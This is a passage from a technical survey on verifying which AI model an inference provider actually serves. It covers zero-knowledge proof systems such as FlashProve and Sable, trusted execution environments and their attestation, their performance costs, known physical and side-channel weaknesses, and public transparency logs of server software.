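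Because $p + 5$ and 5 have the same remainder when divided by $p$, a prover could satisfy an equation between remainders that is false for the actual numbers. A language model's internal sums can get close to $p$. For example, adding 32,768 products of 8-bit numbers can give about half a billion. Solberg therefore limits every intermediate value so that no calculation can exceed $p$.

### Lookup arguments for nonlinear steps

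Some parts of a language model use functions such as exponentials and square roots, which would take many additions and multiplications to reproduce, so proof systems usually replace them with tables. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) uses tables with 65,536 entries, which cover inputs between −8 and 8 for the exponential function. The prover then has to show that every input-output pair it used appears in the table.

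A lookup argument proves this without revealing the inputs. A widely used version, LogUp, encodes each input and output as one number and compares two sums of fractions. Suppose the table contains 10, 20 and 30, and the prover used 20 twice and 30 once. Then for any number $X$,

$$\frac{1}{X-20} + \frac{1}{X-20} + \frac{1}{X-30} = \frac{0}{X-10} + \frac{2}{X-20} + \frac{1}{X-30}$$

The left side lists the values the prover used, and the right side lists the table entries with the number of times the prover used each one. The verifier tests the equation at a random $X$. If the prover had used 25, which is not in the table, the left side would contain $1/(X-25)$, and no set of counts on the right could match it.

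The remainders also create a loophole here. A prover who used the false value 25 exactly $p$ times would pass, because $p$ times anything leaves a remainder of zero. A proof for 16,384 tokens of a model with 32 billion weights is large enough to allow this, since it takes about 700 billion lookups, over 300 times $p$. Sable therefore splits the lookups into groups smaller than $p$ and checks each group separately.

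### Committing to the weights

In the sum-check example, the verifier needed to know that $B(4,3) = 16$ without seeing $B$. A polynomial commitment makes this possible by fixing a formula in advance and later letting its owner prove the formula's value at one point. An ordinary hash wouldn't work, because the verifier would need the whole matrix to check it.

ZKTorch uses a scheme called KZG, which relies on the fact that if $f(3) = 10$, then $f(X) - 10$ is divisible by $X - 3$. For $f(X) = X^2 + 1$, the division gives $X + 3$. A prover who claimed that $f(3) = 11$ would have to divide $X^2 - 10$ by $X - 3$, which leaves a remainder. KZG checks the division at a point that nobody may know, because anyone who knew it could forge proofs. A group of people generates the scheme's public values in a ceremony, and the point stays secret if at least one participant is honest and deletes their part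 of the secret.

Sable and FlashProve, a system from Anthropic, avoid this trust assumption by using Merkle trees. The prover uses an error-correcting code to encode the weights as a longer list, much as Ethereum does with rollup data, so that any falsification affects many positions. The verifier checks a random selection of those positions. NanoZK's commitments also need no ceremony, but a large quantum computer could break them.

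### Replacing the verifier with a hash

So far the verifier has sent random numbers during the proof, so the proof would convince only the person who sent them. The Fiat–Shamir transform removes this exchange. Whenever the protocol needs a random number, the prover computes it by hashing everything sent up to that point, starting with the commitment. The prover can't choose the number, and anyone can recompute the hashes later. The finished proof can therefore convince a stranger, unlike the customer's record of an encrypted connection.

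The prover can still try again by changing some harmless detail and rehashing. If a false claim had one chance in 89 million of passing, a dishonest provider would need only about that many attempts. The chance of success per attempt must therefore be far smaller. For Sable it is about $2^{-103}$, so even $2^{64}$ attempts would have only about a one in 550 billion chance of success. This estimate assumes the hash function's output is as unpredictable as truly random numbers.

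### The cost of proofs since zkLLM

Early systems converted a whole model into the form a general-purpose SNARK requires. Chen and colleagues estimate that such a system could take hundreds of hours to prove a single inference of Llama 2 7B. In 2024, zkLLM reduced proving time by combining sum-check with lookups designed for language models. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports zkLLM's proving time for Llama 2 13B as 803 seconds on one A100, a data-center GPU.

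ZKTorch is designed to cover many types of models rather than one. It translates a model into basic operations, proves each with a method suited to it, and merges the results into one proof. It supports 61 kinds of layers, including those in image and speech models. Chen and colleagues report that merging proofs in parallel made proving up to six times faster, and that the proofs were at most a third the size of those from some specialized systems.

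NanoZK proves each layer separately and links the proofs with a chain of hashes, so several machines can work on one answer. Each proof is only a few kilobytes. Wang suggests checking just the most sensitive layers to save time, but warns that full soundness requires checking all of them. A provider who knew which layers the verifier skipped could cheat in those layers.

*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) proves all the tokens of an answer. It certifies the finished text instead of proving every step of generating it, which would need a far larger proof. Running across several machines, it reached 1,855 tokens a minute.

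| System | Model | Task and hardware | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 13 billion weights | One inference on an A100 | 803 s | – | – |
| NanoZK | One layer, 128 numbers wide | One processor, no GPU | 94 s | 5.7 KB | 1.7 s for the attention part |
| DeepProve | GPT-2 | Whole answers | 174 tokens a minute | – | 1 to 3.7 s |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3 | Whole answers | 86 tokens a minute | – | 1 to 3.7 s |
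| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights | 4,096 tokens on one workstation GPU | 92.5 s | 141 MB | 19 s on one core |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | 1,024 tokens on one H100, in batches | About 9 s | 19 MB | 17 s on 24 threads |

The rows are not directly comparable. NanoZK's measurement covers one small layer, while even GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, each 768 numbers wide. Wang projects that proving all 12 would take about 14 minutes, assuming that a GPU would make the main calculation 15 to 30 times faster. Sable's proofs are not zero knowledge, so they take less computation to produce. Llama 4 Maverick uses only about 17 billion of its weights for each token, so its proofs involve less computation per token than those for the 32-billion-weight Qwen model.

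### FlashProve

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published FlashProve as open-source software on November 2, 2026, after working with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the blockchain company StarkWare. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), Anthropic describes FlashProve as a research prototype and suggests that it could help outside evaluators confirm that the public gets the model they tested, or help detect a compromised server. All the measurements below are Anthropic's own, from a technical report that had not been peer-reviewed.

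Anthropic tested FlashProve on a 4-bit version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. The provider first commits to the weights, which takes about 39 minutes, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. Each customer downloads the 6.5-megabyte commitment once. The provider must make a new commitment after about 16 million requests, because the random numbers that hide the weights protect only a limited number of proofs. Solberg gives the limit as 688,127 batches, or 16.5 million requests at 24 per batch.

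On one H100, a high-end NVIDIA GPU, FlashProve handles about 110 tokens a second. It reaches this speed by processing 24 requests of 1,024 tokens at once, so a full batch takes nearly four minutes. The proof for about 4 kilobytes of text is about 19 megabytes. Checking it takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one. The verifier needs neither a GPU nor the model's weights, which would fill about 200 gigabytes at 4 bits each.

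Proving took 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as processing the same text with vLLM, a widely used program for running models. Ticong points out in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that the vLLM figure is for reading a prompt. Writing an answer takes more GPU time than reading the same number of tokens, so the ratio would be lower for a typical request.

A provider that proved every answer would need dozens of times as many GPUs, and even proving one answer in 100 would add 70% to 95% to the GPU time measured in the comparison. Random audits would be practical, though. Guo and colleagues propose 3,000 proofs a day, which one H100 could produce in less than eight hours at FlashProve's speed.

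Infobae also reports Anthropic's comparison of FlashProve with two other systems. VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens of the same model, which would make FlashProve more than 5,000 times faster if the test conditions were similar. Attestable claims 53 to 77 tokens a second on a different model, a speed of the same order as FlashProve's, but it has not published its code. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that, as of August 12, outsiders could not rerun Attestable's benchmarks or review the security of its method, because the company had not disclosed which proof system it uses. Anyone with an H100 and about 290 gigabytes of memory can test FlashProve's speed.

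FlashProve has several limits:

- It handles at most 1,024 tokens, including the prompt, and most real conversations are longer.
- It supports only mixture-of-experts models, and hides their weights but not their architecture.
- Under the default policy, a proof checks only one token, the one that follows the 1,023 or fewer before it. An optional policy checks every token of an answer, but by a looser standard.
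- It does not check random sampling, so the provider has to pick the most likely token every time.
- It does not check where an answer should end, so an answer cut short passes as a shorter answer.
- The time it takes to produce a proof might leak information about the weights.

Ticong reports that FlashProve is labeled an unmaintained research artifact in its repository, and that Anthropic has announced no plans to use it in its commercial services.

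### Why honest answers fail to match

The most serious obstacle is that a proof needs a procedure that always gives exactly the same result, but services run models in floating-point arithmetic, where the result depends on the hardware and the batch. FlashProve therefore proves a version of the model that uses integer arithmetic. Anthropic compared 192 of the ordinary model's answers with this integer version. Every answer contained at least one token that the integer version would not have picked, according to Ticong.

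Small differences add up over a long answer. On two sets of text from Wikipedia, FlashProve's integer model and the 16-bit model disagreed about the most likely next token at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions, as Solberg reports. If each token matched with a probability of 93.2%, independently of the others, the chance that all of a 100-token answer matched would be

$$0.932^{100} \approx 0.0009$$

or about one in 1,100. A model's own answers are probably easier to predict than Wikipedia articles, so the two versions may disagree less often there. But even at 1% per token, an honest 500-token answer would match completely less than once in 100 times.

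A failed match is therefore very weak evidence that the provider substituted another model. Suppose a customer puts the chance of substitution at 10%. If an honest answer fails to match 99% of the time and a substitute's answer practically always fails, a failed match raises that estimate only to about 10.1%. A failure would be much stronger evidence if the provider had promised to serve the integer model itself, because an honest answer would then always match.

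Solberg takes that approach with Sable. The provider serves the integer model, and the proof covers every token, the end of the answer and the random sampling, whose seed depends on a number from the customer. The integer model is lower in quality than the original. For Qwen2.5-32B, it picked the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions, and its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 8.3% higher. Two newer Qwen3 models lost at most 1.7 percentage points on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics. A provider that used Sable would be selling a slightly different model, so evaluators would need to test the integer version.

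FlashProve's optional policy accepts answers that differ from the integer model's top-ranked tokens, within set limits. This lets ordinary answers pass, but Ticong notes that acceptance does not establish how the provider generated the text. A cheaper model might write text that the expensive one ranks high enough to pass. A customer has to know the limits to judge how much protection a valid proof gives.

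FlashProve-Next, a separate project by the independent researcher Song, tries to prove the floating-point computation directly. While the provider answers a request, its software records the intermediate values and commits to them. The prover later proves that randomly chosen pieces of the computation are correct within the expected rounding error. Each piece starts from the provider's recorded values, so small differences do not build up from one layer to the next.

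Under the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still pass. Song argues that real substitutions usually affect far more than half of the computation, because a cheaper model gets every piece wrong.

The Fiat–Shamir transform chooses the pieces to check, and the number of samples must account for a dishonest provider retrying until it gets a favorable selection. Song assumes up to $2^{64}$ attempts and targets a total chance of success below $2^{-40}$, so each attempt must have a chance below $2^{-104}$. If half of the pieces are bad, each sample halves the provider's chance, so 105 samples are enough. The system makes three kinds of checks, which brings the total to 315 samples. Catching a provider when only 10% of the pieces are bad would take 2,073 samples in total and about 6.6 times as much proving work.

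In a faster setting, where an outside party supplies the random seed after the provider has committed, the prover took about 570 seconds for an answer that a model with 0.6 billion weights wrote in 5.5 seconds. Song's preprint is unreviewed and its largest complete tests used small models, so it is too early to say whether this would work for a commercial service. Song also points out that in any system where proofs of honest answers sometimes fail, the failures depend on secret values inside the model, so an attacker who sees enough of them can learn something about those values, even if the proofs themselves reveal nothing.

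### What the Lean proofs cover

Software can deviate from a protocol even when the protocol has been proved sound. Anthropic's team used Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof, to prove completeness, soundness and zero knowledge for the protocol behind FlashProve. They also wrote a verifier in Lean. According to Help Net Security, a Lean proof shows that this verifier accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers.

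The Lean verifier is slow, so customers would normally use a faster one written in C++, which has no such guarantee. The two verifiers agreed on every proof in the team's tests, but such tests can miss a rare bug that lets a false proof through. A customer with a lot at stake should therefore also run the Lean verifier.

The prover, the program that writes the proofs, has no formal guarantee either. A bug in it cannot make a correct verifier accept a false claim, but it could reveal some of the model's weights, which would matter more to the provider than to the customer. Song adds that the team has proved zero knowledge in Lean for single requests but not yet for batches, which FlashProve relies on for its speed.

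People also have to read the theorems, because Lean can confirm that a statement follows from its definitions but not that the definitions describe what the customer wants to know. Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same protocol, but it provides a tool to help people compare them. The comparison matters more because Claude helped optimize the software.

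### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof links an answer to a commitment, but the customer still has to find out which model the commitment belongs to. For an open-weight model, anyone can recompute Sable's commitment from the published weights. For a closed model, someone other than the provider has to vouch for the commitment, as with the hash in IMMACULATE. An evaluator who requested proofs while testing the model could do this.

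*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a page by the research organization FAR.AI, describes this link between the tested and the running model as a foundation for transparency, because evaluation results may no longer hold after a provider modifies a model. Even a valid proof would not show that the evaluation was good or that the model is safe.

A commitment to a large model also doesn't guarantee a large computation. Song cites research from 2026 on "hollow" models, in which most of the weights are zero or follow a simple pattern. Such a model can have the advertised number of weights and layers while doing little more work than a small one. If the weights are secret, the proof looks the same as one for an ordinary large model. Testing answer quality would help, because a hollow model should perform like a small one.

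The provider may also add hidden instructions to the customer's prompt. A proof about the combined text does not help a customer who can't see all of it, and if the proof covers only the customer's own text, the answer will probably not match. FlashProve-Next deals with this by including the hidden instructions in the commitment. A router is less of a problem, because the customer can check the proof against the prompt they sent and the answer they received, and the check fails if the router changed either one.

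A zero-knowledge proof hides the provider's weights from the customer, but not the customer's prompt from the provider. Wang stresses that the provider sees the prompt in plain text, as in any ordinary service. The provider can keep a copy, sell it or train another model on it without affecting the proof.

### Splitting trust between two servers

Some protocols hide the prompt by splitting it between two servers run by different companies. The customer turns each number in the prompt into two random-looking numbers that add up to it. For example, 7 might become 19 and −12. If a step multiplies by 3, one server calculates 57 and the other −36, which add up to 21, the same as 7 times 3. Neither company learns the original number. Nonlinear steps are harder because the servers have to exchange more masked values.

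The customer must trust the two companies not to share what they receive, since together they could reconstruct the entire prompt. Privacy also does not ensure that the servers use the right model. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) proposes ways to get some verification from an existing privacy system. One of its protocols was about 15 times faster than the best zero-knowledge method for a single pass through Llama 2 7B. The protocol resists many kinds of attack but does not give the same guarantees as a zero-knowledge proof.

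## Hardware that signs a statement of what it runs

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an isolated area of a computer, designed so that the machine's operator cannot read or alter its memory. The processor encrypts this memory with keys that it never releases. It can also sign a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the software it loaded there. A provider can therefore give customers evidence of what software it runs while keeping its own staff from reading their prompts. In good conditions, a TEE slows a model down by a few percent, far less than a cryptographic proof would, but the customer has to trust the company that made the chip.

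In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, Schneier (2025) describes a TEE as a way to separate three jobs: a cloud company runs the chip, a manufacturer secures it, and the customer controls the data. On an ordinary server, the company that runs the machine can also read and change everything on it.

Intel's SGX protects a single program. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a confidential virtual machine, a complete simulated computer with its own operating system. Existing AI software runs almost unchanged in such a machine. But Chrapek, Copik and colleagues point out in *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) that the customer then has to trust the whole operating system.

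### Attestation step by step

Suppose the customer of Model M wants to know what is running on the server before sending a prompt. With TDX, the check goes like this:

1. When the virtual machine starts, the processor hashes the initial contents of its memory. This hash is called the measurement.
2. The customer sends a nonce, a random number that nobody has used before. The virtual machine generates a new pair of keys and puts a hash of the nonce and the public key into a 64-byte field of its report.
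3. The processor adds the measurement to the report. A small protected program from Intel, the quoting enclave, then signs the report with an attestation key. The signed report is called a quote.
4. The customer checks the signature and the chain of certificates behind it, which leads from the attestation key to a key unique to that processor, and from there to Intel. The customer also checks that Intel has not revoked any of the certificates.
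5. The customer reads the version numbers of the processor's security firmware in the quote, and rejects the quote if Intel lists those versions as out of date.
6. The customer compares the measurement with the hash of the software they expect, and checks that the quote contains their nonce.
7. If everything matches, the customer encrypts the prompt with the public key and sends it.

The nonce stops the provider from replaying a quote that it obtained before it changed the software. The key pair stops a router from reading the prompt, because only the virtual machine can decrypt it. The router can pass on a genuine quote, but if it swaps in its own public key, the hash in the quote won't match that key.

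In step 3, the report passes through the host's ordinary software, which the customer has no reason to trust. According to *PAL*M* (2026), the processor therefore adds a check code to the report, and the quoting enclave verifies the code before signing.

The launch measurement doesn't cover software that the virtual machine loads later. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, describe how TDX handles this with a few special registers, which software can extend but not overwrite. If a register holds $R$ and the next file has the hash $h$, the new value is

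$$R' = H(R \,\|\, h)$$

Suppose the virtual machine loads a spying program and then the advertised server. The register's final value depends on both programs and their order, and no later step can restore the value that the server alone would have produced. SEV-SNP lacks comparable registers, so it needs other tools to record what happens after launch.

### Adding the graphics chip

Large models run mainly on GPUs, so a protected processor is not enough. NVIDIA introduced confidential computing with the generation of GPUs that includes the H100. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) explains that the GPU has to work with a confidential virtual machine. The two agree on secret keys and encrypt the data that passes between them. The GPU has to decrypt the weights and the prompt to calculate with them, so its memory holds them unencrypted. That memory is inside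 the same sealed package as the chip, and anyone who tried to tap it would probably destroy the chip.

The GPU also produces its own attestation. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps. The virtual machine sends the GPU a nonce. The GPU returns a report of its state, including the nonce, signed with a key it created at startup. A permanent identity key, burned into the chip at the factory, certifies the newer key. The verifier checks the certificates, asks an NVIDIA service whether any has been revoked, and downloads NVIDIA's list of correct measurements for that version of the driver and firmware. Every measurement in the report must match the list.

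A provider could show a valid quote from one server and a valid GPU report from another, then run the model on a third with no protection. In *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026), the virtual machine avoids this by placing the GPU report and a fresh nonce in the free field of its quote, so the processor's signature covers both. *C8s* (2026), a design for managing many protected servers, likewise puts the GPU's evidence into one combined report, with the processor as the trust anchor.

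This link is only as reliable as the software inside the virtual machine, because that software fetches the GPU report and selects which one to include. The customer therefore needs to know that the measured software checks the GPU it actually uses and does not run if the check fails.

### What the signature proves

A valid combined attestation supports the claim that software with a specific hash started on a processor that Intel vouches for, connected to a GPU that NVIDIA vouches for. The attestation does not cover what the software does.

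If the software is public, the verifier can read it, build it and compare its hash with the signed one. When the software is secret, the hash identifies the program without showing what it does. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) proposes a way to learn more without publishing the code. The developer compiles the secret source code inside one TEE, which signs a statement linking the hash of the source to the hash of the compiled program. Another TEE runs security tests on the same source and signs the results. The verifier checks that both statements contain the same source hash, and that the compiled program's hash matches the one on the running server.

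The developer could run many tests and show only the good results, so Imamura advises verifiers to specify in advance which tests they require. The prototype runs only one security scanner and a syntax check on a Python script.

Even public software can give the operator access to the data it processes. Companies often manage their servers with a program called Kubernetes. Schambach and colleagues point out that its administrator can open a command line inside a confidential virtual machine and read the data there, though the quote would still be genuine. Their system attests the AI program separately and releases decryption keys only to that program. It also disables the functions that would let an administrator copy the program's memory.

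### A correctly attested server with the wrong model

Suppose the provider of Model M publishes its server software, and independent experts find nothing wrong with it. The provider runs exactly this software on genuine chips with up-to-date firmware. The customer checks every step of the attestation, and everything matches.

The server software is perhaps a few gigabytes. The 140 gigabytes of weights are in a separate file that the software opens after it starts, and a setting specifies which file to open. If the operator changes the setting to a model with 8 billion weights, the software loads that smaller model and still answers under the name "Model M". All signatures remain valid because no measurement included the weights or the setting.

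The measured software can hash the weights and include the result in the signed evidence, as Imamura suggests for a secret model behind an open-source server. The customer trusts the reported hash because they have already checked the code that computes it. The developer can instead write the expected hash into the software, which then loads only a file with that hash. The customer then has only one value to check, but the provider must release a new version of the software with every new model.

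*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a system that hashes the weights once at startup and reuses the result for every answer. Hashing 140 gigabytes at two gigabytes a second takes 70 seconds, which is tolerable once a day but too slow for every prompt. The software also has to hash the same copy of the weights that it will use. If it reads the file from disk once to hash it and again to load it, an operator who controls the disk can supply different data the second time.

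The same approach works for settings. Confidential Containers, an open-source project that Imamura describes, uses a policy that lists which software packages may run. The host must enter the policy's hash into a register when the virtual machine starts, and a measured program inside the machine enforces it. The verifier then checks the hashes of the base system, the policy and the package. If the policy also fixes the name of the model file, the operator can't change that name unnoticed.

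Quantization complicates this, because a 4-bit file has a different hash from the original. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes quantizing the model inside a TEE. The developer encrypts the full model for the TEE, where a measured program decrypts it, quantizes it, and hashes both versions. The signed statement contains the two hashes, so anyone can see that the smaller file came from the larger one.

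When the weights are secret, someone still has to link their hash to a known model. Imamura suggests running a benchmark inside a TEE, which then signs the score together with the hash of the weights. A customer who finds the same hash on a running server knows the server has the model that achieved the score, although neither the customer nor the benchmark's designers have seen the weights.

All of this lets the customer verify only which model was ready to answer. To cover a particular answer, *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* describes a system that signs the hash of the model together with the input, the provider's hidden instructions and the output. An outsider can check this signature later.

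### What protected hardware costs

| Test | Hardware | Workload | Reported loss of speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 | Answers from Llama 2 7B | 4% to 8% |
| Schambach and colleagues | One H200 | Answers from Llama 3.1 8B, 1 to 64 requests at a time | 63% falling to 35% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s | Answers from MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion weights | About 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | The same model | About 3% |
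| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Standard software without tuning | 35% to 39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | Training | 10% to 13% |

In 2025, Chrapek and colleagues found that the slowdown shrank as they processed more requests together and gave the model longer prompts. They also ran Llama 2 on CPUs without a GPU. On a single CPU, protection reduced throughput by less than 10% and increased the time per token by less than 20%. Spreading the work over two CPUs raised the loss under TDX to between 12% and 24%.

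Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, explain why the results vary so much. They ran each test twice on the same machine, once with the protection on and once with it off. The GPU calculated at nearly the same speed both times. The slowdown came from communication, because every command from the processor to the GPU travels over an encrypted path when the protection is on. Sending one command took 3.45 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it.

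That delay matters a lot when software sends many small commands. Asad and Grunseid simulated a model that needs about 181 commands for each step of text generation. A step took 2.6 milliseconds without protection and 6.4 with it. When they bundled all the commands into one, a step took 2.50 milliseconds without protection and 2.59 with it. Serving software can usually be changed to bundle its commands, so a 35% loss is mostly a sign of poor tuning. The encrypted traffic between GPUs is harder to avoid and accounts for the slower training.

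The H200 results are harder to explain. A small model finishes each step quickly, so a fixed delay takes up a larger share of its time, and the loss did fall when Schambach and colleagues processed more requests together. But they used NVIDIA's own optimized software. A provider should therefore measure its own workload before relying on the lower figures. Asad and Grunseid work at a company called Confidential.ai, so it would help if someone independent repeated their tests. Their tests also leave out the time needed to start a protected machine and attest it.

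Proofs still take far more GPU time than a TEE. A throughput loss of 4% to 8% makes the same work take 4.2% to 8.7% more GPU time. FlashProve's proofs take 70 to 95 times the GPU time of ordinary processing, so they add roughly 800 to 2,300 times as much GPU time as the TEE does. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate because the two sets of tests used different models and workloads. Even compared with the worst result in the table, proofs would add dozens of times more GPU time. Homomorphic encryption, which calculates with data that stays encrypted throughout, can be up to 10,000 times slower than ordinary computation, according to Chrapek and colleagues.

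Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2026) offer a compromise for GPUs that have no protected mode. In *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference*, an ordinary GPU does most of the calculating while a TEE on the CPU checks the matrix products with Freivalds's method. In their comparison, zkLLM took about a hundred times as long. But they designed the system only to catch wrong results, so an operator could still read the prompt on the GPU.

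### Trusting the manufacturer

A customer who accepts an attestation trusts the chip's manufacturer to design the chip so that it isolates memory properly, to keep serious bugs out of the firmware, and to keep its signing keys safe. Anyone who had those keys could certify a fake chip.

Outsiders can check very little of this on NVIDIA's GPUs. Gu and colleagues had to reconstruct how the protection works by intercepting messages between its parts and reading patents, because NVIDIA has published no full specification and most of the relevant firmware is secret. They could not establish which of the GPU's internal security processors produces the attestation, since NVIDIA named one in a talk and another in its patents. Both processors are inside the protected area, so this uncertainty does not affect security.

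The verifier checks the patch level because firmware sometimes has flaws. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes one that could have let an attacker with physical access run their own code on the processor that enforces the protection. AMD released fixes for several of its server chips on December 2, 2025. After a manufacturer revokes an old firmware version, attestations from machines that still use it fail. Imamura notes that revocation also affects older evidence, such as a signed benchmark score, which someone then has to produce again on an updated machine.

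Encrypted memory can also leak information through its pattern of use. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) responds to research in which a malicious cloud host inferred sensitive data from confidential virtual machines by observing how they used shared parts of the processor. Intel says programmers can prevent this by following its guidelines when they write the software inside the TEE. Such a leak could expose a prompt even if the attestation was correct, so it weakens the claim that nobody read the prompt more than the claim about which weights ran.

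### Who holds the machine

In 2025, academic teams with physical access to servers and less than $1,000 worth of equipment obtained keys that let them forge attestations. A customer who follows the usual verification steps can't tell these forgeries from genuine attestations.

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the new research does not change the company's earlier position that its products are not meant to withstand physical attacks of this type. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for not planning a fix. Schneier objects that attackers with physical access are exactly the threat secure enclaves are supposed to guard against.

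Which side is right depends on whom the customer suspects. A hospital that rents a confidential virtual machine mainly wants protection from hackers, other tenants and curious employees of the cloud company. Few of these people could get into a guarded building and tamper with a running server unnoticed. But a customer who wants to know whether the provider swapped Model M for a cheaper model suspects the provider. If the provider owns the servers, it has full physical access to them, and it could use one extracted key to sign any number of false statements.

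Rezabek and colleagues note that an attestation covers what is running but not where. Customers would receive the same kind of quote whether the provider rented its machines from a reputable cloud company or kept them in a basement.

Rezabek and colleagues propose a remedy that adds a second source of evidence. Many servers contain a trusted platform module (TPM), a separate security chip that keeps its own record of how the machine started. The cloud company issues the certificate for this chip. The verifier requests a statement from the TPM as well as the usual quote, and checks that the measurements in the two agree. The protocol also has to establish that both come from the same physical machine. Otherwise, a provider could combine a TPM statement from a guarded data center with a quote from an unguarded machine elsewhere. The researchers tested the design on servers in Google's cloud.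 The design assumes that the cloud company will not attack its own machines, because the harm to its reputation would outweigh any gain. If the TPM evidence fails, the customer is left with the ordinary guarantees of a TEE.

Cloud companies already differ in what they are willing to sign. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, compares them.

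| Host | Signed evidence of who guards the machine | What outsiders still can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon (Nitro) | Yes, as part of the attestation | Whether Amazon's staff read the memory, which this system does not encrypt |
| Microsoft (Azure) | Yes, in a separate certificate | Whether Microsoft's published code matches the layer that runs beneath the customer's system |
| Google | Not for ordinary confidential virtual machines | What the startup firmware does, because Google publishes the program but not its source |
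| Smaller hosts such as OVH | No | Where the machine is |

Intel has designed a standard to fill this gap, called Platform Ownership Endorsement. The company that guards a machine signs the processor's identification number, and the verifier checks that the quote contains the same number. When the essay appeared, Intel had published the specification but not the tools to use it. A separate project, also called Proof of Cloud, sends people to confirm that a machine is where its owner claims. The essay's author doubts that this can work for large numbers of machines.

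Evidence of location replaces trust in the provider with trust in the host. The essay quotes a former Google engineer, Dionna Glaze, who thinks trying to exclude the host was a mistake. She thinks the technology is useful because it makes compelling a cloud company to disclose its customers' data too difficult technically. She adds that a large cloud company would not risk its business by ordering its staff to steal. The essay still describes legal orders as a concern. It reports that in 2023 the United States issued more than 11,000 national security letters, which demand records and forbid the recipient to tell the customer. A cloud company under such an order would probably also need the manufacturer's keys to get into a TEE.

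Glaze's argument also helps little when the provider and the host are the same company. If Google serves its own model from its own data center, Google's signature would only confirm that Google is guarding the machine. Imamura recommends that a neutral third party host the machines that produce important evidence, such as a benchmark score. A company could likewise serve customers from machines rented from a competitor, but it would then have to trust the competitor's hardware and staff with its weights.

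The essay points out that using several hosts makes false answers easier to detect but puts the prompt's privacy at greater risk. If two independent cloud companies run the same request and should get identical results, an honest company's result will expose a false answer from the other. But both companies hold a copy of the prompt, and either could leak it.

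## Public logs of the software a service runs

An attestation contains a hash of the software on a server, but a customer can't tell from the hash alone what that software does. The program on Model M's server, for example, might delete every prompt after answering it, or it might save a copy. The customer needs to match the hash to code that somebody has read, and needs some assurance that other customers get the same code.

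### From readable source to a client that refuses

A provider can offer both with a chain of five steps:

1. The provider publishes the source code of all the software that handles prompts.
2. Anyone can compile this source and get exactly the same file as the provider, down to the last byte. This is a reproducible build.
3. The provider publishes the hash that a TEE will report after loading that file.
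4. The provider enters the hash in a transparency log, a public list to which new entries can be added but whose past entries nobody can change without detection.
5. The client, which is the program on the customer's own device, asks the server for an attestation before it sends a prompt. It sends nothing unless the attested hash is in the log.

Most software fails the second step unless its developers prepare for it. Compilers often write the time and the names of local folders into the finished file, and two computers may process the source files in a different order. These differences are harmless, but changing even one byte produces a different hash, so a verifier can't tell from the hash whether the cause is harmless or a hidden spying program. Developers can avoid these differences by specifying the exact version of the compiler and of every library, replacing the time with a constant,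 and sorting the files. If several independent people then compile the source and all get 7f3a, the provider has not added anything to the file that is missing from the source. They still have to trust the compiler, because a corrupted one would add the same hidden code for all of them.

Without a reproducible build, researchers can still study the compiled program, as analysts do with smart contracts whose source is secret. This takes longer than reading source code, and they are more likely to miss something.

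Suppose the provider adds a line of code that saves every prompt. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the 2024 description of a system covered below, points out that a new version of a service may begin to log sensitive data by accident. The changed software has a new hash, so clients refuse it until the provider enters that hash in the log, and then they accept it. The log therefore can't stop the provider from releasing bad software, but it preserves evidence of the release. Anyone who watches the log will see the new entry and can ask for the source code, though the server may have saved many prompts by then.

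### Inclusion and consistency proofs

Software logs work much like the transparency logs that first came into wide use for websites. A browser accepts a website's encryption key if a recognized authority has signed a certificate for it. Public logs of these certificates let a website's owner check whether someone else has obtained one for the site. Among other rules, Apple requires any certificate log its devices accept to add new certificates within 24 hours and never show conflicting versions of its Merkle tree to different people.

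The log's operator keeps the entries in a Merkle tree, adds new ones at the end, and regularly signs the current root. An inclusion proof shows that a particular hash is in the log. It is the same kind of Merkle proof used for a single token of an answer.

A consistency proof shows that a newer version of the log contains the whole of an older version, unchanged and in the same order. Suppose a verifier remembers the root of a log with six entries, and the log now has eight. If $h_{1-4}$ is the hash that covers the first four entries, and so on, the two roots are

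$$R_6 = H(h_{1-4} \,\|\, h_{5-6})$$

$$R_8 = H\big(h_{1-4} \,\|\, H(h_{5-6} \,\|\, h_{7-8})\big)$$

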